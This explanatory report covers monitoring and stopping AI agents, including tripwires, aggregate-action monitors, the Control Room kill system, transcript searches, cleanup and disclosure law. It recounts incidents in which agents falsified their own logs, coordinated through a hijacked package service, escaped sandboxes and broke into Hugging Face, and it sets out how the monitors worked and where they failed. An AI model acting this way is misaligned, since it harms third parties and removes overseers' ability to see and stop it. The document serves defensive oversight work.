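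Each log entry also has to identify the run that produced it. If hundreds of agents share one login, as OpenAI's did, a service's access log shows them as one user. The log should be stored where the agent can't edit it, since some of OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their own records.

OpenAI is also adding deception-based tripwires. A common kind is a decoy key that looks usable but only sets off an alarm. No task requires the decoy, so false alarms are rare, and it catches agents that habitually use any credential that happens to work.

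### When every step is permitted

Checking log entries one at a time misses violations that involve several entries. Suppose a support agent has permission to look up any customer's record, because nobody knows in advance which customers will write in. If the agent looks up all 40,000 customers in one night, it has copied the customer list, even though its scope allowed each lookup.

The order of steps can matter as well. An agent may have permission to read private billing notes and to post answers on a public help page, but if it reads the notes before posting, it may publish them. The steps can also be spread across agents. For example, one agent saves a private file to a shared folder, and another, which is allowed to email outsiders, attaches whatever is in the folder. The file then leaves the company even though both agents stayed within their scope.

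A scope statement permits individual actions, but the results an operator wants to prevent often depend on several actions combined. Nobody can check every combination, because a run of 1,900 actions, about the length of Claude Mythos 5's run in the PyPI incident, contains about 1.8 million pairs.

A monitor can instead track a few facts during a run, such as how many records the agent has read, whether any were private, and who else has written to the folders it uses. It checks each new action against those facts. For the support agent, one rule could raise an alarm after 200 lookups in a day, and another could hold any public post that follows a private read. Both rules will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. To detect cooperation between agents, the monitor has to keep these facts after a run ends and compare them across runs.

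In OpenAI's current monitoring, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool calls, its available reasoning and the full sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. When OpenAI replayed a few situations in which a model had misbehaved during internal use, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. A monitor that Anthropic built to review transcripts afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

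### OpenAI's missed signals

Around May 26, an internal team at OpenAI saw message-board activity and internet access that the rules did not allow. The team could have asked for the runs to stop, but OpenAI's report describes no response. Closing the message board and the internet route in May might have kept the research model from learning to use them during training, and would have made the June takeover of the package service less likely.

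On June 27, a security tool detected a sweep of the research network for open connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other systems, so the responders knew most of what would make the July attack possible. The on-call staff could have stopped the run but advised that this wasn't necessary. Agents had gained administrator rights over the service the evening before but didn't run their own plugin on it until June 29. Stopping the run on June 27 would have kept the plugin from running and probably prevented the July 4 outage. The advice is easier to understand because ExploitGym is a hacking test, where suspicious activity is normal. But comparing the activity with the test's declared scope would have shown that the package service was not a target.

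The outage led to another alert on July 5. This time, responders found an unauthorized administrator account, new repositories, and plugins that could run commands. They took the service offline, saved its storage for investigation, and revoked the agents' credentials. Responders had identified a message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize that it existed or why it mattered. OpenAI repaired the service without addressing the behavior of the agents that had attacked it.

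Cyber tests resumed on July 7. Whoever approved the restart could have first required an explanation of why agents had taken over a package service. The attack on Hugging Face came from the resumed tests, so keeping them paused would have prevented it, at least that month.

Agents reached the internet just after midnight on July 8 (all times are UTC). They obtained Hugging Face's production credentials at 04:38 on July 11 and ran their first command on its servers at 16:07. Stopping them within the first 76 hours would have prevented the entire break-in, and stopping them later would still have prevented most of the damage. Nobody at OpenAI intervened, and Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13.

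OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans, but OpenAI made this assessment already knowing what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody acted on June 27.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. At 12:03 on July 19, a security tool detected unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets and taken control of the machine that hosted the service.

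On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in a stranger's online account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and come across the same account during its own investigation. OpenAI then recognized that its agents were probably responsible, 55 days after its staff had first seen the message board. By then, stopping the agents could limit the damage to OpenAI's own systems but could no longer protect Hugging Face.

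### How quickly a run has to stop

OpenAI's alarms worked better than its decisions about them. Under its rules since August, the monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of surfacing concerning activity. If the system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it calls the safety, security and research teams at any hour. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

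The second rule changes what happens when staff are unsure. On June 27, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. This rule would have required a pause. On July 19, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

OpenAI did not meet this target on September 20, when an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job kept running for about two and a half more hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch had failed.

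OpenAI has since automated some of the steps that relied on people. Under the plan it published in November, its systems stop a research job when monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI is also working on ending tests automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that carries out these stops. It tracks research jobs that use a model and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

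1. A monitor or a person decides to stop a job, and Control Room receives the job's identification number.
2. The job asks for more output from the model, as an agent does after every action.
3. The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores the results of earlier permission checks. OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request from the jobs it covers, which include all of OpenAI's frontier research. A fault in Control Room can therefore interrupt a lot of legitimate work, but an agent can't keep running by disabling it. Researchers also don't have to remember to build a stop into each experiment.

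The attack on Hugging Face gives a sense of how much agents can do during these delays. The agents involved took roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, a combined average of about five a minute.

| Time until the stop | Actions at the average rate |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 150 |
| 1 hour | 290 |
| 2.5 hours | 730 |
| 5 hours 34 minutes, as on July 19 | 1,630 |

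The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic system decides to stop the job. If notification and review each take their full 30 minutes, the agent can keep running for about an hour before that. Automatic stops are therefore most useful for violations that are easy to recognize, such as the use of a decoy key or a connection from a sandbox that should have none.

A company that sends all its prompts through one gateway can build a simple version of Control Room by having the gateway refuse requests from any run on a stop list. The company should then practice stopping a run, given what happened on September 20.

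### Searching old transcripts

Live monitoring can't detect incidents that happened before it began, so operators also need to search their records. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR's independent investigation, Anthropic discovered by chance that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the January incident. The second search included training runs, tests unrelated to cybersecurity and the logs of sub-agents. Its initial scan selected 9.2 million of about 481 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review more closely.

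With this many transcripts, even a very accurate reviewer raises many false alarms. If the closer review wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 1,000, it would produce about 9,200 false alarms, or roughly 1,300 for each of the seven runs involved in the known incidents. Spending five minutes on each false alarm would take one person about 770 hours, or 19 working weeks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same work would take nearly four years. For real cases to make up half the alarms, the rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1.3 million.

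The initial scan makes the search practical, since the 0.1% false-positive rate would produce 481,000 false alarms if applied to all 481 million transcripts. But the closer review cannot recover incidents that the scan misses. If each stage independently detects 95% of real incidents, the two together detect about 90%.

The second search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that detects only about half of all incidents could plausibly find all four by luck. Anthropic also knew about those incidents when it designed the search. A stronger check would be for someone outside the search team to plant varied, artificial violations among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

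A company can search for past incidents only if it still has the records. Anthropic found its January incident seven months later. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the earliest case OpenAI disclosed that September dated from the previous October. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days would have found neither incident.

### Cleaning up after a stop

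Stopping a model does not undo what it has already done. During the July attack, agents installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Stopping the agents would have cut off new commands but left the script running.

Responders should save a copy of the evidence before deleting anything. OpenAI identified its agents' part in the attack largely because it had preserved the files the agents stored in the stranger's account.

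They then have to revoke every credential the agent used, created or could have read. Some credentials stay valid long after the run ends. On July 9, for example, the rebuilt package service issued access tokens that were valid for a year. Agents later stole the key the service used to sign administrator tokens. Revoking individual tokens would not have been enough, because the agents could have made new ones until OpenAI replaced the key.

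In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and shut down six groups of containers. They also wiped the machines they knew agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster. Rebuilding is safer than removing only the changes they had found, because leftovers from earlier agents had made the July 19 takeover possible.

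Even a broad shutdown can miss a model version that is still in use. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped, but they later found another version still in light use and shut it down on July 29. A central list of running jobs, such as Control Room's, should make such misses less likely.

Before work restarts, someone with the authority to refuse the restart should confirm that the cause is both understood and fixed. OpenAI's new response plan will specify who can pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

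### Telling the people affected

The owner of an affected system may be able to limit the damage, but only after learning about it. Hugging Face investigated the attack for days without knowing who was responsible. Anthropic notified everyone affected by its four incidents, but the January case was at least seven months old by then.

Low-impact cases can also be detected and reported too late. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The site had marked the tip as spam, but if it had seemed credible, officers could have spent those two months following a false lead in an unsolved murder.

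OpenAI set itself disclosure deadlines in September. According to Fried and Sabin, it will publish a case within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other organizations, can take longer. Any employee can propose a case for disclosure and can appeal to senior leaders if overruled. The policy is voluntary, and an OpenAI research lead told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards.

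California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's AI Act set minimum duties for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI's governance framework covers models regulated by these laws. The California law gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It defines critical safety incidents mainly as those involving deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, but includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The EU law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the accompanying voluntary code of practice allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. The false police tip probably met neither law's threshold.

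These rules for developers don't cover most companies that only use agents, but those companies still have duties under privacy law and their contracts. In the EU, a company generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator of a personal data breach, which an agent can cause by opening records it had no permission to read. These deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they don't shorten the time it takes to notice one.
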